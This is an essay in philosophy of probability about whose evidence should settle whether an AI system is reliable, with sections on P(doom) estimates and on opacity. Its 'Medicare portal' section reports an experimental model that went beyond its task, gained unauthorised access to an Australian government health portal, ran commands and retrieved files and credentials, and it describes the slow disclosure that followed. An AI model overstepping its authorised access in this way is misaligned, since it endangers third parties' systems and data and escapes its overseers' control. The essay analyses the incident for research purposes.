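What should the hospital do if it has read only the tester's report and knows that the laboratory has a secret result? It can try to estimate the pooled probability. From the tester's result, R has a probability of 0.75, so the chance that the system passed the laboratory's test is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2, or 0.65. A pass would put the pooled odds at 12 to 1, a probability of about 0.92, and a failure would put the probability at about 0.43. The average is:

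0.65 × 0.92 + 0.35 × 0.43 ≈ 0.75

The hospital's best estimate of the pooled probability is therefore the figure it already had. For anyone who reasons by the rules of probability and whose evidence is part of the pool, the expected value of the pooled probability equals her present probability. Secret evidence can make the hospital's figure differ from the pooled one, but the hospital can't use it to decide whether to raise or lower its figure. At most, the hospital learns that it might be worth waiting or asking.

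Published evidence partly avoids this difficulty because people can look it up. However, they may not have time to read it all, and a developer can choose what to publish.

Scattered evidence can also conflict. Multiplying the odds takes account of results that point in opposite directions, like the laboratory's and the tester's. But if one team reports that a system scored 95% and another reports that it scored 60% on the same run of the same test, at least one report is false. If evidence is knowledge, the pooled evidence can't contain both scores, because only truths can be known. It may still contain the correct score, but someone who has only the two reports can't tell which one that is.

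Pooling evidence can also create a subtler problem, even when everything in the pool is true. Suppose an engineer knows from an accurate log that a system passed 95 of 100 trials. An auditor has a memo whose writer sincerely but mistakenly claims that the log is corrupt. The pooled evidence includes both the engineer's knowledge of the result and the auditor's knowledge that the memo exists. But if the engineer read the memo, she would have a reason to doubt the log and might no longer know how many trials the system passed. So the pool contains a fact that someone who had all the pooled evidence might not be able to know. Defenders of the view have to say whether K is what people know separately or what they would still know after talking to each other. The second answer seems better suited to public decisions, but it makes humanity's evidence depend on a conversation that may never take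 place.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that it did not intend to release. One task was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the model had difficulty finding the information and took actions the company had not authorised. The model gained non-public access to a portal for statistics about Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and ran commands, retrieved internal files and wrote its own files. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that anyone's medical records were accessed.

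Let R be the proposition that this model uses only authorised access when it does research tasks. The breach is a counterexample, so anyone who knows about it should give R a probability of 0. Estimating the probability of a weaker R, which allowed a few exceptions, would require counting the tasks as well as the breaches, and at first only OpenAI could do that. The table shows when the breach was part of each kind of evidence. It omits the knowledge shared by everyone in the world, which presumably still doesn't include the breach.

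| Date in 2026 | Pooled evidence | Shared by OpenAI and Services Australia | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 June | Apparently not | No | No |
| 12 August | Yes | No | No |
| 10 September | Yes | No | No |
| 15 September | Yes | Yes | No |
| 24 September | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Apparently, no human knew about the breach on 18 June. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's systems had failed to detect it. OpenAI must have had some record of the run, because it later found the breach by reviewing past activity. Whether an unread record counts as humanity's evidence is a hard question for the view. An unread journal article counts as published evidence because somebody could look it up, and OpenAI's staff could have looked up the record. But if K includes everything somebody could find out, it is no longer the evidence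 humanity has, and it might even include the results of easy tests nobody has run.

The published evidence about OpenAI's models changed before anyone found the breach. In July people learned that OpenAI agents had hacked into Hugging Face, an American technology company. A reader could then reasonably have lowered her probability that other OpenAI agents, including models she had never heard of, would stay within their authorised access. The incident also led OpenAI to review its earlier training and testing.

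TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) says OpenAI discovered the Australian breach on 11 August. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), emails and other documents that the government later gave to parliament show that OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August. From then on, the probability of R was 0 on the pooled evidence, but everyone outside the company could still reasonably assign it a higher probability. The model had not changed between June and August. For almost a month, only people at the company that had trained the model knew about the breach, not the agency that ran the portal.

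OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, early on 10 September. The government didn't learn of the breach that day, because the email went to an address for tip-offs from the public and nobody at the agency noticed it for almost 36 hours. The people who opened it on 11 September may not have known at once that the breach had happened. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that the mailbox tends to receive hoaxes. The agency's security staff began checking the claim on 14 September and confirmed the next day that the portal had a weakness of the kind OpenAI described. This supported OpenAI's account but didn't prove that anyone had used the weakness.

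Some of the agency's staff knew on 15 September, but Information Age reports that the Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear until nine days after the email. The Australian government therefore knew on 15 September if a group knows whatever any of its members knows, but it learned later if a group knows only what the members who need the information can obtain. Bird's idea that a community can know things as a whole is most convincing when its members can find one another's results, which these officials could not do.

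The email also illustrates the difference between a report and a fact. OpenAI wrote in the email that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, the passwords or keys that give access to a system. According to the later account that IT-Online reproduces, the model did retrieve credentials. If that account is right, "the model accessed no credentials" was never part of anyone's evidence, however confidently a reader of the email believed it. The reader could still know that OpenAI had reported finding no evidence of access.

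On 16 September, while the breach was still secret, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, along with six reports. Tom's Hardware says that none of this appeared to mention the Australian incident. The framework puts incidents that affect outsiders on a slower track, which would explain the omission. A reader who took the six reports for a complete list would have been misled, but she could have learned from the framework that the lack of reports about outside victims was only weak evidence that there were none.

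The published evidence partly caught up on 24 September, Australian time, after Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, who was in New York, announced the breach. TechRadar noted at the time that how the agent got in was still not public. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), an apology dated 28 September, added details. By then OpenAI had also blocked live internet access in the environments where it runs such research tasks. That changed the conditions in which its models work, so it bears on how likely another breach is, but it doesn't make R more probable for the June model.

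At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had learned "that it is better to inform, even with partial information". The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that he also supported mandatory reporting of breaches. A reporting deadline would limit how long evidence could remain in the pool without reaching the people who need it. In November the government accepted a review's recommendation to consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the published proposals create no new duty and set no start date.

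Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) reports that the government published the recommendations without the review's findings. The officials who wrote the review may therefore know things about the breach that the public does not. Much of what the public knows about who had which evidence, and when, comes from the documents the government gave to parliament on 23 November. In September nobody outside OpenAI and the government could have worked out what humanity's evidence was.

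## The decision-maker's own evidence, or no single number

On the own-evidence view, the probability that should guide a decision is relative to everything the decision-maker knows, because nobody can act on evidence they don't have. For example, while OpenAI kept the Medicare breach secret, Services Australia could not use humanity's pooled evidence to decide how to protect its portal. On this view, a regulator and a developer who know different things can give R different probabilities and both be right.

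### Why a decision-maker should use everything she knows

Suppose a regulator must decide whether hospitals may use a new diagnostic system. Approving a reliable system would gain 10 units, approving an unreliable one would lose 40, and refusing approval would gain and lose nothing. If p is the probability of R, the expected value of approval is:

10p − 40(1 − p)

This is positive only if p is above 0.8. The published records support a probability of 0.85, which gives approval an expected value of 2.5. But the system failed a test in the regulator's own laboratory that reliable systems pass 80% of the time and unreliable ones 20%. Given all the regulator's evidence, p is about 0.59 and approval has an expected value of about −10.7. If the regulator relied only on the published records, it would approve a system it had good reason to think dangerous.

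The regulator can also work out what the test is worth before running it. If it approves the system only after a pass, its expected gain is 5.6 units, compared with 2.5 if it approves without testing. If evidence is free and the regulator follows the rules of probability, more evidence cannot lower its expected gain, because it can still make the choice it would have made without the evidence.

The own-evidence view doesn't reward this regulator for staying ignorant. The test is worth up to 3.1 units to the regulator, so on the evidence it already had, refusing to give up one unit for the test would be a mistake. A developer may have no such reason to test. If patients would bear most of the harm from an unreliable system, the developer may do better by not finding out. So the view still leaves a need for rules that make developers run tests.

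### Can each side keep its own number?

A more serious objection is that the view gives people no way to settle a public argument. If the developer says 0.95 and the regulator says 0.59, each can reply that its figure is correct on its own evidence.

The natural answer is for the regulator and the developer to exchange evidence instead of conclusions. The regulator can show the developer the failed test, and the developer can produce records that the regulator hasn't seen. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes a similar exchange in California, where oil companies, fishermen, environmental groups and government agencies had disagreed for decades about old offshore oil platforms. Once they had a shared model, they could discuss particular assumptions and options, and 20 of the 22 organisations agreed on a plan. But they were choosing from a set of options, so they could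 agree on one without agreeing on every probability.

Exchanging evidence resolves less disagreement when people start from different assumptions. A commenter on *the basic argument for ai safety*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, disputes the premise that artificial superintelligence has at least a 1% chance of arriving within five years. The commenter reasons that people might develop it in any of a great many decades, so the probability for any particular decade is very small. The two sides disagree about what to expect before looking at the details, as two people can about the last ball in Carnap's urn. Neither is relying on secret test results.

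### The case against using any number

Perhaps no body of evidence now supports a usable number. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue this about existential risk, the risk that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology). People often call the probability of such a disaster P(doom). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says there is no standard method for calculating it, and that each estimate reflects one person's judgement about things like how soon powerful systems will arrive and how hard they will be to control.

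Narayanan and Kapoor start from the premise that a state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so a policymaker who acts on a probability must be able to explain it to the public. They exempt companies and other private decision-makers, who may find such forecasts helpful. Their position is therefore compatible with the own-evidence view when a developer is deciding what to do with its own system. They then consider three ways a forecaster might persuade a sceptic.

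Inductive estimates use past cases, as when an insurer predicts a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers. For extinction caused by AI, people have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as comparisons. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They accept that every choice of reference class involves some judgement, but think the problem is far worse here than usual.

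Deductive estimates use a theory. For example, astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones, and physicists can use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact must be to raise enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. The probability of a catastrophe from AI depends on technological progress and on what governments do, and nobody has a comparable theory of either.

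That leaves subjective estimates, which come from a forecaster's judgement. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median AI expert put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median forecasting expert put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the forecasting experts said close to zero. The participants had spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

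Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show why a good track record isn't enough to justify trusting a forecaster about rare events when she gives no reasons. One forecaster knows the true probability of every event and reports it. Another also knows the true probabilities but reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. She could therefore overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000, yet reliably showing that she is the worse forecaster would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

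They conclude that governments should choose policies that make sense across a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk.

### Replies to the sceptics

A reader commented under the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary and would probably make things worse. The reader added that policies should also help if the risk turns out to be high.

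Their answer would presumably draw on a footnote, where they say that people who want to limit others' freedom have the burden of justifying their estimates. Someone can accept this principle about the use of state power without thinking that the risk is low. Suppose a restriction would do 1 unit of harm and a catastrophe would do 1,000. The restriction does more good than harm if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than 0.1 percentage points. A government that rejects it because it expects a smaller reduction has made an estimate, however rough, but a government could also reject it without making an estimate, because it cannot justify the restriction to the people whose freedom it would limit.

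Some writers think that rational people can't avoid using probabilities. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) cites strong arguments from decision theory for using them to represent uncertainty. Even if those arguments succeed, they show only that a decision-maker should have a probability, not that it will be good enough to justify a law to everyone else.

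*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* considers two views that philosophers who dismiss AI risk might hold, that the risk is negligible or that we should ignore it even though it isn't, and finds both unreasonable. Narayanan and Kapoor hold neither view. They say that governments should do something about the risk but should not base restrictions on the available numbers.

Rowe and Beard (2018) argue in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments* that a wide range of estimates isn't a reason to ignore a risk. They cite an estimate, with 90% confidence, that the annual probability of accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia is between 0.001% and 7%. They think policymakers should pay the danger more attention because the upper figure is so high. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that this argument holds only if somebody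 can justify the upper figure, which they doubt anyone can do for AI.

Their arguments only partly apply to R. A hospital can check a diagnostic system against thousands of past scans, so an inductive estimate of its accuracy may be quite good. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves think that people can usefully forecast AI's performance on well-chosen tests. The arguments are stronger if R is the claim that a system would behave as its developers intend if it had far more power than any system has had before, because nobody has a record of such cases or an established theory of them.

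### Four layers of safety

One way to make a difficult estimate easier to examine is to break it into parts. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, describe four ways in which humanity could survive AI over the next few thousand years:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans research that would make AI extremely powerful.
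- Alignment: extremely powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

They treat these as layers of protection, so that humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. "Destroyed" here includes a drastic, lasting fall in population and a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, as well as extinction. If T, C, A and O stand for the success of the four layers in order (T here is technical plateau, not training history), then:

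P(doom) = P(not-T) × P(not-C | not-T) × P(not-A | not-T and not-C) × P(not-O | not-T and not-C and not-A)

If each layer has a 50% chance of success once the earlier ones have failed, P(doom) is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. The table gives this result and four others from their paper. The middle columns show each layer's chance of success if the earlier ones fail.

| Outlook | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | P(doom) |
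|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6.25% |
| Has most hope for alignment | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 21.6% |
| Has most hope for a ban | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 65.6% |

The strong optimist thinks each layer is nine times as likely to succeed as the pessimist does. The formula multiplies the four layers' chances of failure, so their estimates of the risk differ by a factor of 6,561. Cappelen and colleagues still think the risk is probably at least 5%. To get it down to 5%, someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance must give alignment or oversight at least a 75% chance in the remaining cases. Cappelen and colleagues find that much confidence hard to justify, given the difficulties they raise for each layer.

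The formula leaves open whose evidence should supply the inputs. In *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, Vredenburgh (2025) describes it as a model that different parties to the debate can use. This makes it helpful on the own-evidence view. The moderate optimist and the person with most hope for a ban can compare their inputs, see that they disagree most about technical plateau and oversight, and then discuss the evidence for those.

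A single average can hide such disagreements. Someone who thinks the strong optimist and the pessimist are equally likely to be right would give doom a probability of about 33%, which neither of them would accept. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, argues that averages mislead when the inputs to such a calculation range over several orders of magnitude, and prefers to present the whole distribution. A person still needs the average for an expected-value calculation, but the distribution shows her how much she might gain by investigating first.

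### What the calculation leaves out

In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where we can measure the odds, from uncertainty, where we can't. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, uses this distinction to argue that the survival-stories model omits important kinds of uncertainty.

Grossi first argues that if powerful AI arrives, people will probably use AI to oversee AI, which will work only if the overseeing systems are aligned. He supposes that half of oversight's 50% chance of success depends on aligned AI. If alignment fails, oversight then has only a 25% chance of success, and P(doom) rises from 6.25% to 0.5³ × 0.75, or about 9.4%. If a third of oversight's chance depended on aligned AI and another third on a ban, P(doom) would be about 10.4%.

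Cappelen and colleagues had already defined oversight's 50% as its chance of success once the other layers have failed, so these figures don't correct an error in the formula. Grossi's assumptions also conflict. He says that aligned AI would certainly provide oversight, so oversight of that kind must be as likely as alignment, which is 50%, but he uses 25%. His argument still shows that someone with no opinion about oversight shouldn't automatically give it a 50% chance. She has to consider what she could infer about oversight from the failure of the earlier layers.

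Grossi then considers what he calls state-space uncertainty, meaning that we may not know all the relevant possibilities. Decision theory usually starts from a list of possible states of the world, which *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) calls a list of "known unknowns", so it leaves out any possibility that nobody has thought of. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) gives an example from the space shuttle. Engineers analysed the rubber seals in its rockets, but their model didn't adequately account for how the seals would behave at a launch temperature below the range they had studied.

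Cappelen and colleagues suggest that one could add a layer for any other way of surviving. Grossi objects that nobody could tell how likely this layer was to succeed. If it has a 50% chance of success, P(doom) falls from 6.25% to about 3.1%. If we then discover that it contains four separate ways of surviving, each with a 50% chance of success, P(doom) falls to about 0.4%. He concludes that we probably can't give P(doom) a number or even a range, only a value that depends on what we assume about the unknown possibilities.

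He also discusses option uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the consequences of a choice. Suppose an attempt to ban AI research also ends funding for safety work. If someone builds a powerful system anyway, people may have only outdated methods for controlling it, and the attempted ban will have made oversight less likely to succeed. The formula can include this effect, since it uses the probability that oversight succeeds after a ban has failed, but only if the person estimating that probability thinks of the effect. Cappelen and colleagues say in a footnote that, for choosing a strategy, the more relevant figure may be the probability of doom if people adopt that strategy. Calculating that figure for a ban would require accounting for the harm that attempting one might cause.

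Dung makes the related criticism that the four stories may leave out other ways of surviving, such as a world with so many powerful AI systems that none of them can take control. The method therefore gives only an upper bound on P(doom). Arguments that describe particular routes to catastrophe give only a lower bound, because they may leave out other routes. Dung recommends using both methods. If the lower bound were higher than the upper bound, we would know that at least one estimate was wrong.

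In their reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept that they have given an upper bound but doubt that it is much too high. They compare it to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the obvious reasons she might not, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter. The list could be incomplete, but it would be strange if she stayed away for a reason that wasn't on it. However, we have seen many people miss parties, whereas we have never seen a civilisation face superintelligent AI. The result is also an upper bound only if the inputs are right. Someone who is too optimistic about the four listed stories can get a figure that is too low, even if they have missed other stories.

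### Separate numbers for evidence and ignorance

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends that policymakers ask for more than a probability. He imagines a six-sided die of which we have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. Someone who goes by the sides she has seen might put the probability of rolling a star at 1/3. Lohn instead gives two figures. The first, which he calls Belief, is 1/6, because the evidence shows a star on only one side. Subtracting the evidence against a star, the two blank sides, leaves four sides that could have one, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. The gap between the two figures is due to our ignorance of the other three sides.

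Lohn applies this to a study in which a sceptical group gave an AI catastrophe a probability of 0.001 and a concerned group gave it 0.25. He shows that both groups could have the same Belief in catastrophe:

| Group | Evidence for catastrophe | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| Concerned | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 0.25 |

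The probability in the last column is the evidence for catastrophe divided by the total evidence for and against it. On these figures, the groups would disagree only about the evidence against catastrophe and how much they don't know. Lohn presents this as a mathematical possibility, but he thinks the groups' reasons suggest that they also differed over the evidence for catastrophe.

He proposes also asking experts how strong the evidence is that an event will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't. A regulator could ask the same questions about R. An untested system and a system with equally strong evidence for and against it might both get a probability of 0.5, but the answers would distinguish them.

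The method also has problems, several of which Lohn acknowledges. Experts still have to put numbers on things they may not know, and there are competing rules for combining their answers. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of a catastrophe and 85% certain that there won't be one, while another is 20% and 80% certain. One rule gives a combined Belief and Plausibility of 0.042 each. Another gives a Belief of 0.03 and a Plausibility of 0.32.

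### Different purposes

Rowe and Beard distinguish three uses for probabilities of catastrophe. A government needs an accurate figure if it wants to predict a risk in order to compare the costs and benefits of reducing it. To set priorities, it only needs to know which risks are more likely than others. People who want to coordinate their efforts may need only a figure or an upper limit that they can all accept for the time being.

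Rowe and Beard discuss how accurate an estimate must be. One can extend their point to background knowledge to say that the right K also depends on what the probability will be used for. This middle view is a reconstruction.

For a public ranking of risks, K might be the published evidence, so that others can check the order. For licensing, it might be everything the regulator has the power to demand, with higher standards where mistakes would be worse. According to an appendix to *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), the understanding a decision requires depends on both the uncertainty and how critical the decision is. The appendix contrasts a coding agent that schemes against its users with a future superintelligence. The harms the coding agent could cause are easier to list and guard against.

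To assign blame, we should set K to what the developer knew at the time and what it should have found out. Apparently nobody knew on 18 June that OpenAI's model had broken into the Medicare portal. To judge whether OpenAI had been careless before then, an inquiry would ask how probable such a breach was on the evidence OpenAI had or could have obtained with reasonable tests. To judge how OpenAI behaved after 11 August, the inquiry would include the breach in K.

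The middle view doesn't have to conflict with the own-evidence view. The members of the inquiry should use everything they know to decide what to recommend, including what OpenAI learned later. But they also have to answer a question about the evidence OpenAI had in June, and knowing what happened next doesn't change that answer.

A developer can also use a probability's purpose as an excuse to leave out inconvenient evidence. It might calculate one probability from its published tests for a press release and a lower one from its private records for its insurers. Rowe and Beard warn that people easily misapply a figure produced to raise awareness or justify research when they later decide how to spend money on reducing the risk. The developer's customers could similarly misapply the figure in the press release unless the developer tells them what evidence it left out.

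## What not knowing the internals does to the probability

Even a developer that publishes all its test records can't explain how its system works inside, because the developer doesn't know. This opacity limits the background knowledge, no matter whose knowledge should count. People disagree about whether opacity makes R improbable, makes the probability of R impossible to estimate, or leaves the estimate unchanged but with less evidence behind it.

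### What developers know and what they don't

Sam Baron, a philosopher at the University of Melbourne, explains in the ABC radio interview *AI, reliability and trust* (2025) that we understand the basic architecture of AI systems and know how to train them. But nobody built the trained network block by block, so looking at its billions of connections doesn't show how it processes information. Developers still know a lot about the training data and can record what a system does.

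Duede (2022) points out in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* that anyone with access to a network can read all the numbers in it. But people lack an interpretation of those numbers that would let them see how the parts combine to produce an answer about, say, tumours or galaxies.

According to *Aligning AI Through Internal Understanding* (2025), not knowing a system's internals makes it difficult to tell whether its decisions reflect sound reasoning, accidental correlations or misaligned goals. A diagnostic system might detect the shape of a tumour, or it might detect a mark that one hospital's scanner leaves on the images of its sickest patients. Either way, it would do well on that hospital's past scans. We also may not know which aims, if any, a language model represents internally.

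Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, distinguishes two senses of opacity. The first is a property of the algorithm, which has so many interacting elements that little can be said about why it behaves as it does. The second is a limit on people, who cannot work out, alone or in groups, which of those elements mattered for a particular output. A tool that summarises a network's workings could reduce the first kind of opacity even if nobody could ever follow the full calculation.

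### Does opacity make reliability improbable?

Learning that a system is opaque lowers the probability that it is reliable only if unreliable systems are more often opaque than reliable ones. If nearly all large neural networks are opaque, reliable or not, learning that this one is opaque barely changes the probability. Duede similarly says that our inability to evaluate a process does not mean the process is unreliable. Anyone who argues from opacity to a low probability therefore needs another premise, usually that there are far more ways for a system to be unreliable than reliable.

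Gyges's *Counting Arguments and AI* collects examples of this reasoning from people who think that advanced AI will almost certainly kill everyone. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known of them, considered all the minds that can be specified in a trillion bits or less. There are about two to the power of a trillion of these, and he wrote that any claim about all of them has that many chances to be false. According to another passage that Gyges quotes, a superintelligence with a randomly generated utility function (a ranking of possible outcomes) would be unlikely to want anything we consider worthwhile.

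To turn a count of possibilities into a probability, we have to give each possibility a weight. The principle of indifference gives them equal weight if we know no reason to prefer one, so the probability can change with how we divide them up, even if we learn nothing new about the system. If the system is either reliable or not, R has a probability of 1/2. Suppose we split "not reliable" into three kinds: the system makes false statements, it pursues aims its developers didn't intend, or it fails in unfamiliar conditions. (We count a system with several of these faults under the worst.) That makes four possibilities, and R has a probability of 1/4. If we instead split the reliable systems into three kinds and leave the unreliable ones as a single group, R has a probability of 3/4.

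Measuring a quantity instead of counting kinds doesn't remove the problem. Suppose we know only that a system makes between 1 and 100 errors per 1,000 answers, and R is the claim that it makes at most 10. If we spread the probability evenly over the error rate, R has a probability of about 0.09. But we could also describe the system by the average number of answers it gives per error, which is between 10 and 1,000. R is then the claim that this number is at least 100, and if we spread the probability evenly over it, R has a probability of about 0.91.

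Some defenders of indifference answer that we should look for a measure that gives the same result under every equivalent description. The physicist E. T. Jaynes argued in 1973 that this solves a famous puzzle about the chords of a circle. It seems to work here too. If we give equal probability to equal ratios, so that 1 to 10 errors is as likely as 10 to 100, then R has a probability of 1/2 whether we measure errors per answer or answers per error. However, this measure works because we decided in advance which descriptions were equivalent. That was easy for the error rate and its inverse, but nobody has a comparable list of equivalent ways to describe a mind.

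People have suggested measures for minds anyway. One could give more weight to aims with shorter descriptions, halving the weight for each extra bit. But the length of a description depends on the language, as Goodman's "grue" shows. In a language with a single short word for "whatever the developers intend", that would be one of the simplest aims. One could instead count all the possible settings of a network's parameters, but most of those produce noise, and developers don't choose settings at random.

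A defender of the counting argument can reply that the exact measure hardly matters, because the aims we would welcome are so specific that they get a tiny share under almost any measure, unless somebody deliberately builds information about human wishes into it. Gyges answers, in effect, that training does this. Developers train systems on text that people wrote, towards targets that people chose, and usually start from earlier systems they have already studied. Gyges compares this to evolution. A protein for detecting green light would be very unlikely to arise from scratch, but it is about 96% similar to the one for detecting red light, so one could evolve from the other fairly easily.

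This seems right about which population matters. The relevant measure is how often training of this kind produces a reliable system, which is P(R | T and K) again. Gyges quotes the claim that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained". A count of possible minds can't support "no matter how it was trained", because it doesn't include training. But Gyges's objection doesn't show that P(R | T and K) is high either. Human text contains plenty of bad aims, and Gyges accepts that incautious developers could still cause a disaster. The size of the space of possible minds does show that dangerous minds are possible, which few people on either side deny.

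### A range instead of a number

If no measure has a better claim than the others, perhaps we should stop looking for a single figure. Supporters of imprecise probability represent a person's evidence by a whole set of probability assignments, each of which the evidence permits. The lowest and highest values in the set mark the ends of a range. (Lohn's Belief and Plausibility form a range of a similar kind.)

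For example, in the argument from training history, R had a probability of 0.9 if scoring well in training goes together with being reliable (proposition G), and 0.2 if it does not. If we have no idea how probable G is because the system is opaque, then P(R | T and K) could be anything from 0.2 to 0.9.

New evidence moves every value in the set. If reliable systems pass a test 80% of the time and unreliable ones 20%, a pass raises the bottom of the range from 0.2 to 0.5 and the top from 0.9 to about 0.97. After five independent passes, the range runs from 0.996 to 0.9999. So as long as the tests are independent, the imprecision in the probability that a system is reliable can become negligible even if the system stays completely opaque.

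If the range instead starts out as everything between 0 and 1, it never narrows, because however many tests the system passes, some starting values are so low that they remain below one half. This unrestricted range seems the natural way to represent what Plantinga calls an inscrutable probability. But then his space traveller could never learn that her radio was reliable by checking its reports, unless she received one that an unreliable radio could not have sent. Plantinga says that she could learn it, so she can't have started in total ignorance, and the same should hold for someone who tests an opaque AI system.

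A range also complicates decisions. The regulator who gains 10 units by approving a reliable system and loses 40 by approving an unreliable one needs a probability above 0.8 to approve. After one pass, the range is 0.5 to 0.97, so the expected value of approval is anywhere from −15 to about 8.6. A cautious regulator would judge by the worst value and refuse. Another rule would permit either choice, since neither is better at every probability in the range. People can bet without revealing a definite probability, although critics claim otherwise. A person whose range is 0.2 to 0.9 can accept a bet on R that wins 10 and loses 1, because that bet is favourable whenever the probability of R is above 1/11. Her acceptance shows only that the bottom of her range is above 1/11.

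### The same estimate with less behind it

In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), the economist John Maynard Keynes distinguished the probability of a conclusion from the weight of the evidence for it. New relevant evidence can raise or lower the probability, but either way it increases the weight, because we have more evidence than before. Keynes said he was unsure how important weight was.

The weight of evidence behind an estimate matters most when new evidence arrives. Suppose an assessor represents her uncertainty about a system's success rate with a beta distribution, Beta(a, b), which spreads probability over the rates from 0 to 1. Her estimate is a / (a + b). Each further success adds 1 to a, and each failure adds 1 to b. Beta(9, 1) and Beta(900, 100) both give an estimate of 0.90, but the second takes far more evidence to shift.

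| Starting point | Estimated success rate | Estimate after one failure | Probability that the rate is at least 80% | Probability that the rate is at least 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(9, 1) | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.37 |
| Beta(900, 100) | 0.90 | 0.899 | almost 1 | almost 0 |

Opacity reduces the weight of the evidence and leaves the estimated success rate alone, but it can still change the probability of R, as the last two columns show. R is often the claim that the rate reaches some threshold, and the probability of that claim depends on the weight. With little evidence, a system that looks 90% accurate could easily be 95% or 75% accurate. With a lot of evidence, the assessor can be confident that it meets a threshold of 80% and equally confident that it misses one of 95%. Less weight pulls the probability of R away from the extremes, so opacity can make a weak system look more promising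 and a strong one more doubtful.

The same test record can deserve less weight when we don't know a system's internals, because we may overcount the independent observations in it. Suppose a system answers 900 of 1,000 test questions correctly. The questions come in ten kinds, with a hundred variants of each, and the system gets every variant of nine kinds right and every variant of the tenth wrong. For predicting how it will handle an eleventh kind, the test is closer to ten observations than to a thousand, and Beta(9, 1) is the better description. A tester who wrote the questions with the ten kinds in mind can spot this, but she may miss it if the system sorts questions in a way she has never thought of. Someone who understood the internal workings would know which questions the system treats as the same, and therefore how many separate tests it had passed.

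This account seems the most accurate of the three for an ordinary AI system with a test record. Not knowing the internals is not in itself a reason to expect failure. The test record usually narrows the range of plausible probabilities, but by less than you would expect from the number of tests.

### Relying on a device that nobody understands

Some philosophers hold that we can know a system is reliable without any understanding of how it works. In *Trust, Explainability and AI*, Baron (2025) argues that the kinds of trust appropriate for AI do not require an explanation. In an interview, he asks us to imagine that someone finds an alien device in a field. It recommends recipes, and after long use she discovers that it is very good at matching her tastes. Baron thinks it is perfectly fine for her to rely on the device, even if explaining it were impossible in principle.

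His device is much like Plantinga's radio on the distant planet, but Plantinga's traveller stops believing what she hears. The stories are consistent because the traveller hasn't checked any reports, while the cook has eaten the dinners. Baron adds that doctors can measure a diagnostic system's accuracy in different countries and conditions by comparing its outputs with the facts. An explanation would make people more willing to rely on the system. It would also help someone challenge a decision. For example, a government might tell her that she owes a debt and be able to say only that the AI worked it out. But she could need an explanation to challenge the decision even if the system was never wrong.

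Ning Fan replied to Baron that opacity makes AI systems inappropriate objects of trust. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, thinks Baron's case is stronger than Fan allows, if people have a sound inductive basis for their trust. Much of this exchange is about what counts as trust. The important question for R is when past successes are a sound basis for expecting more.

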